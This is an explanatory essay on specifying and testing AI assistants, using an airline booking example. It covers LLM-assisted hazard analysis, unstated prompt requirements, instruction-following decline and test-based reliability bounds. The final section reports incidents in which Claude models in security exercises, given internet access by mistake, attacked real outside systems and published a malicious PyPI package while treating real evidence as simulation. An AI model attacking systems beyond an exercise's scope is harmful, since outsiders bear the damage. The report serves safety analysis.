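
In the third row, a business-class passenger wants an earlier flight. The assistant sees a free seat, cancels the existing booking and then finds that someone else has bought the seat. The cancellation rule permits cancelling any business-class booking that the customer has not started to use, so an assistant that follows the rule perfectly can strand a passenger.

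*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) provides a template for the constraint: "Controller X shall not provide CMD Y when E". For the airline, the assistant must not cancel a booking that the customer wants to replace until the replacement is confirmed. Experienced staff may secure the new seat first out of habit and never think to mention it to an interviewer. The fourth step is to ask why the assistant might cancel too early anyway. It might mistake a search result for a reservation, so a second requirement could be that the booking tool must return a confirmation number and the assistant must wait for it.

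### STPA with a model

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), an early attempt to find hazards with ChatGPT, found the results inadequate unless experts intervened. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) left the first two steps of STPA to people. They gave GPT-4o the *STPA Handbook*'s diagram of an aircraft braking system, along with losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA judged 39 of the actions and 49 of the scenarios correct and useful.

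The second figure is hard to accept as stated because the prompt included some hazards from other systems in the handbook, and 22 of the scenarios addressed those, including a satellite communication error that stops data collection. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend these scenarios as valid because STPA allows a scenario to link directly to a hazard, but they are of no use to someone designing aircraft brakes. Both figures also measure only how much of the output was good, not how many unsafe actions the model missed.

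*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) addresses some omissions by having a program create a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. However, the model also proposes the controllers and commands, so the program creates no slots for any that the model leaves out. With identical settings, five models produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system on average. The study has no expert analysis for comparison, so the longer lists may contain more real hazards or just more entries.

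Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool itself, treating the model, the automatic checks and the supervising engineer as controllers. The hazards included a report issued with unresolved errors and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. They derived 21 principles from these hazards for writing an analysis and 8 for the surrounding system, such as logging every call to the model. When two strong Claude models analysed the tool, a keyword search of their output found 18 of the 21 writing principles and all 8 system principles. For a weaker pair of GPT-4o models, the counts were 12 and 3.

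The prompt already contained the principles, so this is weaker evidence of rediscovery than it seems. But copying doesn't fully explain the result, because the weaker pair mentioned none of the 8 principles when it analysed hardware with the same prompt. When it analysed the tool, it mentioned more of them with no principles in the prompt (4.7 on average over three runs) than with all of them (3.0).

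A separate experiment gives better support for the 21 writing principles. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to induce faults such as inventing a citation or skipping a type of unsafe action. Adding the principles raised the model's average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05. Specific prompting can help a model avoid such faults, but it does not ensure that the model will identify the right hazards.

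### Why a missing hazard is worse than a vague one

A missing hazard is harder to catch than a vague safety goal. A reviewer can question a vague goal, and later work tends to expose it, because nobody can test a phrase like "when necessary" without asking what it means. A missing hazard leads to no safety goal, requirement or test, so the system can pass every check while the hazard remains.

Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and found that missed rare hazards were a recurring problem. They propose that future evaluations measure coverage of an expert-written reference list, as the user-story experiment did, but treat the list as a baseline rather than ground truth. Completeness can't be truly measured because nobody has a count of all real hazards.

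Filling every slot, as Tetteh and colleagues' program does, makes a list complete relative to a description of the system, but it doesn't show that the description includes everything relevant. The rental company could have analysed every command of its anti-theft device and still left ferries out of its diagram. Checklists have the same limit, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for experts to judge whether a checklist is sufficient. Tetteh and colleagues built this caution into their tool, which flags the word "complete" in an analysis as overconfident.

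Experts know things that are not in the prompt, such as how much 33 metres helps a driver who is already slowing down. They can also question the description itself and ask where else customers might take the cars. Gangopadhyay and colleagues want reviewers to check each item against its source, then accept, reject, edit, merge or split it and record why. Engineers can then use the record to reconsider the decision when the product changes.

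Expert review does not prove completeness either. Nouri and colleagues' reviewers disagreed about whether the pipeline had identified the relevant events. Human workshops also vary in quality. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) observes that the success of HAZOP, a long-established workshop method based on guide words, depends greatly on the analyst and how the team interacts.

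### Hazards that the experts had missed

Workshops miss hazards, so a model can be useful even if it misses some too. The best evidence comes from *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026), which studied software that plans radiation treatment for cancer patients. Experts had already analysed this software twice, listing 68 possible failures for one type of treatment and later 290 for the wider workflow. A team of physicists, engineers and developers then prompted four models to find more. The models produced 190 candidates. The team removed 44 as vague or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, leaving 79 that were not in the earlier analyses.

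The team then scored each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales, without consulting the models' scores, and multiplied the results:

risk priority = severity × likelihood of occurrence × difficulty of detection

Three of the 79 scored above 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study. The highest score, 360 (8 × 5 × 9), was for staff skipping a manual quality check because they assume the software or a colleague has done it. Two groups of users in South Africa found this plausible, although their own procedures guard against it.

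The study had no second team looking for new failures without a model, so some of the findings may be due to the fresh look rather than the models. The top item also resembles one from an earlier analysis, in which staff skipped the check because they trusted the automated plan too much. Even so, using the models led experts to write down three serious risks that two previous analyses had not recorded in that form.

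The models were much worse at ranking the risks. They gave an average risk priority of 110, while the experts gave 36. In SAFARI, by contrast, written reasoning led models to dismiss many risks that experts took seriously. A team therefore cannot correct a model's ratings by always adjusting them in the same direction.

Comparisons between models and experts have had mixed results. In *Beyond Words* (2024), a study of risk analysis for mission-critical systems, models added risks to the reference list and the human experts never did. SafeTRANS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes a tool that guides a model through a structured process on a manufacturing example. The tool saved expert effort and did better than an off-the-shelf model, but its list was less complete than one made by experts alone. These results are compatible because a model can miss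 hazards that experts find and still find some that they miss. The airline would do best to have its staff write their own list first, then ask a model what else could go wrong when the assistant cancels a booking. Checking the extra suggestions takes little time, and staff who haven't yet seen the model's list are less likely to repeat its omissions.

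## How reliably models do what a prompt says and leaves unsaid

The airline now has a list of requirements from interviews and hazard analysis. The developer puts the list into a system prompt, and the assistant starts answering customers. How well the assistant serves the airline then depends on how often it follows the prompt and what it does in cases the prompt doesn't mention.

A prompt is underspecified when it omits an essential requirement, so that inconsistent behaviours all comply with it. Suppose the airline's prompt does not tell the assistant to secure a new seat before cancelling the old booking. The assistant would then comply with the prompt even if it cancelled first and left the passenger without a seat. It may also secure the seat first in one conversation and cancel first in the next.

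### What models do when the prompt is silent

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet unstated requirements. They collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks (giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code), such as mentioning the visa rules of a suggested destination or keeping an explanation under 500 words. About a third came from published prompts. GPT-4o proposed the others by brainstorming what could go wrong or looking for faults in smaller models' answers, and three people who knew the task picked out the important ones.

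Each test prompt consisted of a one-line task description and 10 of the 20 requirements. The researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. This let them compare how often outputs met each requirement when the prompt stated it and when it did not.

Each of the 60 requirements needed its own check, or validator. For each one, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote either a short program or a step-by-step checking plan, and GPT-4.1 mini carried out the plans. A person then reviewed 1,095 of the verdicts, split evenly between passes and failures where possible, and agreed with 95.6% of them.

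Three models took part: Llama 3.3 70B, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and o3-mini. Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the share of outputs that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. Yet in 41.1% of cases the model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its outputs. The rate varied widely with the kind of requirement (the kinds overlap):

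| Kind of unstated requirement | Cases where at least 98% of outputs met it |
|---|---|
| Concerns format | 70.7% |
| Comes from a published prompt | 65.2% |
| Applies to every output | 53.2% |
| Concerns content | 39.9% |
| Concerns style | 32.0% |
| Applies only under some condition | 22.9% |
| All | 41.1% |

Without being told, models are good at doing what nearly everyone wants in nearly every answer, such as starting with a summary. Yang and colleagues think companies have trained these habits into the models. The figure for published prompts suggests that developers often specify things the model would do anyway. Developers seldom write down conditional requirements, which models miss most. Only 14.3% of the requirements from published prompts were conditional, compared with 40% of the whole set.

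The 22.9% figure is probably too high. The validators counted a conditional requirement as met whenever it did not apply, so a requirement that applies in one conversation out of a hundred would score 99% even if the model ignored it whenever it applied. Requirements from hazard analysis are nearly all conditional, since they prohibit a command in certain circumstances. For example, a model needs to secure the new seat first only when a customer wants to replace a booking, and to acknowledge a death only when a customer mentions one.

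Reading sample conversations is a slow way to find such gaps. Suppose a requirement applies to 20% of outputs, the model violates it in half of those, and the developer notices every violation. Each output then has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and the chance that at least one of *n* outputs reveals it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The developer would need to read 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding the problem. This number rises quickly for requirements that apply less often. For the same reason, a test run with no failures is only limited evidence that rare failures won't occur.

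An assistant could also ask when something is missing, but models tend to assume instead. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries, and split them into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Average performance across 15 models was 90% when they received the whole instruction at the start and 65% when they received it in pieces. The models' best attempts got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a great deal. They often filled in missing details early, proposed a full solution and then relied on it even after later messages had contradicted it. Nobody had told them to ask questions first, so a better system prompt might recover some of the loss. But airline customers also explain what they want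 piece by piece, and an assistant that has already cancelled a booking can't fix the mistake just by revising its answer.

### When somebody edits the prompt or updates the model

Stating a requirement can help even when a model already meets it unasked, because unstated behaviour is less stable. Yang and colleagues measured how much the success rate for a requirement varied across prompts that contained different sets of other requirements. The standard deviation averaged 8.9 points for unstated requirements, more than twice the figure for stated ones. Conflicts between stated requirements caused some of their variation. When they removed every requirement that conflicted with another, the figure for stated requirements fell to 0.8 points, while the figure for unstated ones stayed above 7. A developer who adds a line about baggage could therefore change how the assistant treats bereaved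 customers if the prompt doesn't mention them.

Model updates have a similar effect. The researchers ran the same prompts on three versions of GPT-4o from 2024 and three versions of Llama 3. Most success rates stayed the same or improved, but 22.9% got worse. Success rates fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August versions of GPT-4o, for example, product descriptions became 48% less likely to be easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support. At that rate, an airline that relied on a model to meet 50 unstated requirements would see its success rate drop by more than 20 points on about three of them in a typical update. The airline might not know about the update, because providers sometimes change models without notice.

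The researchers repeated the work on health advice and lesson planning, with similar results. Large regressions affected 4.3% of unstated requirements and 2.3% of stated ones. Models guessed 25.1% of the unstated requirements, fewer than in the original work. The update comparison covers only 2024 versions, so it does not show whether newer models are more stable between versions.

### Why stating everything is not a cure

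Putting every known requirement into the prompt is only a partial remedy, because models can become less reliable at meeting each requirement when given many at once. When Yang and colleagues stated a single requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When they included 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B.

Some of the loss came from conflicts between requirements. In about 11% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered the success rate of the other by more than 5 points. For instance, asking for a code explanation that a beginner can follow made models less likely to describe how the code handles errors. Other losses involved no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success rate for using analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points when the prompt contained 18 other requirements, and the researchers attributed this to a limited ability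 to follow many instructions at once.

An average of 85% may sound tolerable, but a customer whose booking disappears gains nothing from the 18 requirements that the assistant did meet. What matters is often the share of replies that meet all of them. If every requirement has the same success rate *p*, and failures are independent of one another, that share is *p*ⁿ for *n* requirements:

0.987¹⁹ ≈ 78%

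0.85¹⁹ ≈ 5%

The first line uses the rate for requirements stated singly and assumes it stays the same when all 19 appear together. The second uses the rate GPT-4o achieved with all 19 together. Most of the failures therefore come from the drop in the rate for each requirement, though even at 98.7%, more than a fifth of replies would break at least one requirement.

The true share could be quite different, because neither assumption holds exactly. Success rates are unequal, which makes their product smaller for a given average. A single weak requirement also limits the share. If fewer than a fifth of code explanations use analogies, fewer than a fifth can meet every requirement. Dependence between failures can raise or lower the share. With an average success rate of 85% across 19 requirements, each reply has 2.85 failures on average. The share of perfect replies could then be anywhere from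 zero, if the failures are spread out, to 85%, if they all fall in the same replies.

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested how well multiplying the success rates of individual instructions predicts how often a model follows all of them. Models received up to ten compatible instructions about matters such as keywords, length and punctuation, which a program can check. GPT-4o followed all ten in only 21.3% of its answers. Across six models, the prediction was off by 34 points on average when it used rates measured for each instruction alone, but by only 2 points when it used rates measured with the other nine present. Treating instructions as independent is therefore a fair approximation when they are simple and compatible, provided the rates already include the effect of the other instructions. The 85.0% does include it, so a result of about 5% is plausible,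 although the requirements behind it conflict more often.

The same study also gives reason for caution about how compliance is measured. When GPT-4o rather than a program judged the answers, it found that 65.7% followed all ten instructions. *What Prompts Don't Say* uses a more careful method, in which each validator checks one requirement and a person reviewed a sample. But if each verdict has a 95.6% chance of being right, the same multiplication gives only about a 43% chance that all 19 verdicts on a reply are right. Validators this accurate can track average compliance, but they can't reliably identify the replies that met every requirement.

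### How much newer models have improved

Most of these rates come from 2024 models, and some have since improved greatly. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included 68% of them. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI applications, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* (2026). The new models scored so close to 100% at 500 words that Arize had to extend the test. At 5,000 words, GPT-5.5 included 99% and Claude Opus 4.7 about half. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750.

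The failures had also changed. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and said the task was impractical, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could use its whole output allowance on reasoning and return almost no report. Even a model that includes 99% of 5,000 required words omits 50 of them. Arize takes the results as evidence that developers can now write very long prompts, but acknowledges that including words is only one kind of instruction.

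Some of the same models did much worse in tests of other kinds of rule. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between 1 and 12 constraints from a set of 36 types, which included writing an exact number of paragraphs, making each sentence longer than the last and never using a certain letter. GPT-5.5 satisfied every constraint in at least half of its answers when given up to six, and Claude Opus 4.7 when given up to five. Twelve of the models could not do this with more than two.

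Part of the difference is that Arize reports the share of instructions followed, while Vasileva counts an answer only if it satisfies every instruction. The kind of rule matters too. A model meets a rule requiring a certain word as soon as it writes that word, but it can break a rule about sentence length at any point until the answer ends. With each added constraint, models' ability to follow structural rules like this fell twice as fast as their ability to follow rules about words and letters. Vasileva also found that Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when its output limit was raised from 4,096 tokens (units of text) to 16,384, so some of the failures in such tests may reflect a tight limit on length. The figure of six is not a limit for the airline's prompt, because nobody asks the assistant for hidden messages or sentences that get steadily longer.

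Her data also show that multiplying averages is risky. With eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time, whereas 0.41⁸ is less than 0.1%. Within each model, failures were nearly independent, apart from cases such as a wrong sentence count that breaks every rule about sentences. The discrepancy probably arises because the 41% averages strong and weak models, and the strong ones produce most of the perfect answers.

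*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, July 2026) tested prompts closer in length to real system prompts. Eliav asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present, such as a word-count range and an exact closing sentence, and the rest required or forbade particular words. A program checked each answer, and the table gives the share that followed every rule.

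| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 or 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

Having more rules to satisfy explains only part of this fall. If the success rate of each rule stayed the same, doubling the number of rules would square the share of perfect answers. Claude Sonnet 5 would then drop from 23.8% at 40 rules to about 6% at 80, but it produced no perfect answers in 160 attempts at 80 rules. The model followed each rule less reliably as more were added, even though the added rules were the easier ones about single words.

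Eliav also varied the layout of the rules and their place in the prompt. No layout was best for every model. Headings and bullet points made little difference compared with plain text, except that Qwen 35B did 4.8 points worse with them at 160 rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash did badly when 40 or more rules came as continuous prose or a table, often returning a fragment of its own checking instead of an essay. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share of rules that Claude Haiku followed by 6.6 points at 160 rules, and lowered Gemini's by 8.7. Developers can easily test such changes, but the results may not carry over to another model, where the same change may do harm.

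In all these tests the rules apply to a single text, so each new rule also makes the task harder. In an extreme case, Harada and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when writing code, kept its lines within the length limit 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. It is hard to say how much of such a drop comes from the model losing track of rules and how much from the difficulty of satisfying them all at once.

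Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, removed this second difficulty with a deliberately meaningless task. The model receives a stream of unrelated nouns and a list of rules such as "replace *lake* with *stone*", and no rule affects any other. From 642,430 replacements, Kutomanov estimated that GPT-4o mini can hold about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of replacements correctly. When every word needs replacing, the number falls to 18 or 19. Each doubling of the list cuts the odds of a correct replacement by about a third, and rules far down a long list are followed less reliably than those near the top. A model therefore loses reliability as rules accumulate, even when they don't compete. However, this capacity has been measured only for one small model from 2024, and 95% accuracy would be too low for a system that cancels people's flights.

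An airline prompt contains fewer rules than most of these tests, but its rules are more complicated. The nearest comparison is *AGENTIF* (2025), which uses instructions from real agent applications. These average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, including conditional ones and rules about tools. Even the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions, according to Kutomanov's review of earlier work. The review also describes AdvancedIF, a set of 1,645 expert-written dialogues in which GPT-5 met every criterion 77.9% of the time. Model judges scored both tests, and the models tested were from 2025. Stronger models have appeared since, and the trend suggests they would do better, perhaps much better, but none of the results gives a reason to expect complete compliance.

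### Remedies and what they gain

Yang and colleagues tried four prompt optimisers on prompts with 19 requirements, using Llama 3.3 70B. OpenAI's optimiser rewrites the prompt once without running it. COPRO tries several versions and keeps those whose outputs a model gives the highest overall scores. The other two, which the researchers built, use the requirements themselves. COPRO-R works like COPRO but uses the validators' average result as the score. The Bayesian optimiser leaves the wording alone and searches for the best subset of requirements to state. The table shows the average share of requirements met, including those the prompt did not state.

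| Prompt | Code explanation | Travel advice | Product descriptions | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% | – |
| OpenAI's optimiser | 77.4% | 79.8% | 84.5% | +0.8 points |
| COPRO | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% | +2.2 points |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% | +5.8 points |
| Bayesian optimiser | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% | +3.8 points |

The two methods that use requirements gained 4.8 points on average, though less than one point on travel advice. Some of COPRO-R's advantage comes from efficiency. With as much money to spend on code explanation, ordinary COPRO tried far more versions and came within 0.2 points of COPRO-R. The gains also do little for the share of perfect outputs. COPRO-R raised the average from about 80% to 85.5%, which under the earlier assumptions raises the chance of meeting all 20 requirements from about 1% to about 4%.

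The Bayesian optimiser gets its result by dropping requirements, on average more than half of them, which shortens the prompt by over 40%. Dropping them is sensible where the model would have met them anyway, as it would for many of them. But unstated requirements are about twice as likely to regress substantially at the next update. The optimiser also weights all requirements equally. Unless the airline gives cancellations more weight, the optimiser would choose a prompt that causes more wrongful cancellations if the improvement in tone were slightly larger.

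*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) describes another remedy, which is applied to the response after the model has produced it. This method raised the rate of instruction following by up to 7 points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten. The paper also presents a tool that scores how much the instructions in a prompt conflict, so that developers can see how much a new instruction is likely to reduce instruction following.

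Vasileva tested three more techniques, each on a few models. Asking the model to plan first made no consistent difference. Having it check and revise its answer, or giving it five attempts and counting a success if any of them worked, let it handle one or two more constraints. Five attempts brought only about two-fifths of the gain that independent attempts would have, because a model that fails a prompt once tends to fail it again. A real application would also need a way to recognise which attempt had succeeded.

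Eliav advises developers who reach about 40 simultaneous rules to stop polishing the prompt and divide the work between several turns, tools or checks. *AGENTIF* likewise suggests splitting long instructions between subtasks. The airline could use one prompt for cancellations and another for baggage, so that each contains only the relevant rules. Splitting would plausibly help, since performance falls as the number of rules grows, but Eliav leaves testing it to future work.

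A prompt's effects can change with the next edit or model version. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping one list of all known requirements, stated or not, and running a validator for each whenever the prompt or model changes. The developer can then reconsider which requirements the prompt needs to state. Yang and colleagues did not try this with working developers, so nobody knows how many failures it would catch in practice. It also takes a lot of computation. Their experiments needed more than 1.5 million model calls for 60 requirements, though checking one new version would take far fewer.

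The airline's test conversations matter as much as its validators. A check that the assistant secures the new seat first will always pass if no test customer asks to replace a booking. Each conditional requirement needs conversations that trigger it, including some in which the customer reveals the crucial fact late. An undiscovered requirement has no validator, so an update can change that behaviour without failing a test. The airline does not have to depend on compliance rates for the cancellation rule, because ordinary code can refuse an ineligible cancellation whatever the model outputs.

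## Why good test results are not a safety guarantee

Suppose the airline tests its assistant on 1,000 conversations in which customers ask for cancellations they are not entitled to, and the assistant refuses every time. This result shows that the assistant is safe only if 1,000 trials are enough, real customers resemble the test customers, nobody changes the prompt or the model afterwards, and following the cancellation rule protects passengers and the airline. Any of these conditions can fail even when the assistant passes every test.

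### How much a clean record shows

Assume that every conversation has the same unknown probability *p* of ending in a wrongful cancellation, that conversations are independent of one another, and that the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones. The chance of *n* conversations without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An upper bound on *p* with 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

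(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts an upper bound of 3/*n* on the failure rate when *n* trials produce no failures. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one test in twenty would come out clean. For 1,000 trials the bound is 0.3%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot establish that. If 100,000 ineligible customers ask for a cancellation each year, the clean record is compatible with 300 wrongful cancellations a year. A single failure among the 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

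To support a claim of less than one failure in a million, the airline would need 3 million conversations without a failure. Aircraft makers face a much harder target, because each failure condition that could be fatal may occur at most once in a billion flying hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that system failures should cause less than one accident in 10 million flying hours, and that a large aircraft has perhaps 100 such conditions. By the rule of three, showing that one of them meets the target would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running side by side.

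Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined a shortcut in which engineers fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. For one program with six recorded bugs, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last one alone would take more than 300,000 years of testing to find.

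Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. If someone with no prior opinion sees a program run for *t₀* hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is one half, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. Greater confidence needs strong reasons beyond the test results, and a good track record for the method adds less than people expect. If ten similar projects have all succeeded, the paper's formula, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), gives the eleventh a 92% chance of success. The airline therefore learns little about rare failures from ten other companies that use similar prompts without trouble.

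### Why the bound may not apply to the assistant

These calculations describe one fixed program in one pattern of use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. Customers might type anything into a language model, so its pattern of use is hard to sample. Rephrasing instructions can lower accuracy even when the meaning stays the same. On Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a public dashboard of agents handling airline requests, the eight most robust agents kept between 84% and 98% of their accuracy when researchers rephrased the instructions this way.

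A large test can also contain very few trials of the case that matters. If only 20 of the 1,000 customers want to replace a booking, the bound on failures in that situation is about 15%, however well the other 980 conversations went. If the airline adds more of these conversations, it needs to estimate how often each situation arises to calculate an overall failure rate.

Editing the prompt makes earlier test results unreliable. Suppose the assistant fails once in 1,000 trials, and the developer adds a sentence that fixes the failure. The 999 successes came from the old prompt, and the new sentence may have changed the assistant's behaviour on other inputs. Repairs to ordinary code raise the same problem, and in the view of Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to be confident that a fix has introduced no new fault is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Engineers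 can at least inspect which parts of the code a change affects, whereas a developer has no comparable way to tell which conversations a new sentence in a prompt will affect. An update by the model's provider can also change behaviour in all conversations, as the regressions between versions of GPT-4o showed.

### Failures that cluster, and pass^k

Testers can easily run many trials by repeating a few conversations, but 100 scripted conversations run ten times each are not 1,000 independent trials. The repeats count in full only if success depends entirely on chance. If it depends entirely on the script, they add no information, and the bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.3%. Agents fall somewhere between these extremes, and a measure called pass^k helps show where.

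Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) traces it to τ-bench, the 2024 forerunner of the benchmark with the airline policy, and contrasts it with the more common pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can pick the best of five drafts. Pass^k is closer to what an airline needs, because every customer gets one attempt. If the agent succeeds on task *t* with probability *p*ₜ, and there are *T* tasks, then

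pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Tᵏ) / T

Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on each task, and another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth. Both average 90%, but pass^3 is 73% for the first and 90% for the second. A pass^k well above the average success rate raised to the power *k* therefore means that failures are concentrated in particular tasks.

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a simulated cockpit. Twelve models each made three attempts at each of 73 emergency tasks, such as restarting an engine in flight. A run counted as a success only if the model achieved every goal without breaking any safety rule. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* measures pass^4 on bank customer service tasks, where the agent has to find the relevant policies among 698 documents.

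| Test and model | Average success in one run | All runs succeed, if every task were equally hard | All runs succeed, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit, GPT-5.6 Sol (3 runs) | 72.6% | 38% | 53.4% |
| Cockpit, Gemini 3.5 Flash (3 runs) | 59.4% | 21% | 42.5% |
| Cockpit, Qwen3.7 Max (3 runs) | 58.9% | 20% | 50.7% |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 (4 runs) | 25.5% | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| Banking, GPT-5.5 (4 runs) | 37.4% | 2% | 20.6% |

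Failures cluster in every row, but they also depend heavily on chance. In 30.6% of the cockpit study's model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. For ten of the twelve models, more than half of the steps omitted in a failed run were ones the same model had carried out in another run of the same task. The models did not have the aircraft's written procedures, so the study does not show how well they follow a prompt. Most failures were incomplete procedures rather than dangerous acts. Gemini 3.5 Flash broke a safety rule in only one of its 219 runs.

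Researchers disagree about whether better models are becoming more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task. They found only small gains in overall reliability despite large gains in accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and agents tended to choose similar actions across runs but in a different order. Order matters when, for example, an assistant cancels a passenger's old booking before securing the new one. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), by contrast, reports that agents mostly called the same tools in the same order but varied the details they passed to them, with no significant effect on success.

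*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), which tests agents that diagnose faults in computer systems, found a large gain in consistency when a stronger model, Sol, replaced Luna. The share of cases solved in at least one of three runs rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from about a third to 7–8%. Scores have also kept rising. Artificial Analysis lists a best result of 51.3% on the banking test, and *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs on 21 programming tasks.

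The programming result also shows how much the success rate depends on the choice of tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once and failed the other in all three runs, which accounts for three of its five failures. Without that task, the success rate would have been 97% instead of 92%. As models become more consistent, a larger share of their failures will come from tasks that they always get wrong. Such failures are easy to reproduce and investigate when the task is in the test set, but repeating other tasks will not reveal them.

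Clustering also weakens the case for having a second model check the first. If each missed one wrongful cancellation in a thousand, and their errors were independent, both would miss only one in a million. Butler and Finelli examined the same idea for flight software, where separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. In the best-known experiment, by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Language models can share mistakes too. Yuan and colleagues read the reasoning of four models and found that in four of the twelve emergency scenarios, at least three models gave the same kind of plausible reason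 for departing from the aircraft's manual. A second model may still catch many errors, but the airline would have to measure how many.

### When an assumption in the prompt is false

More trials do not help if the test and the specification rest on the same false assumption. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents of this kind. Claude models were attempting security exercises in which the model attacks a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access. A configuration error had given them access, and they broke into real systems belonging to outsiders.

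In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement was that the exercise harm nobody outside it, and the specification was to obtain the hidden text by attacking the target. The argument that meeting the specification would satisfy the requirement relied on the assumption that every machine within reach belonged to the exercise, so no attack could hurt an outsider. That assumption was false, and because none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope, nothing else in the instructions protected outsiders.

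The models had evidence that they were not in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from that run separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions.

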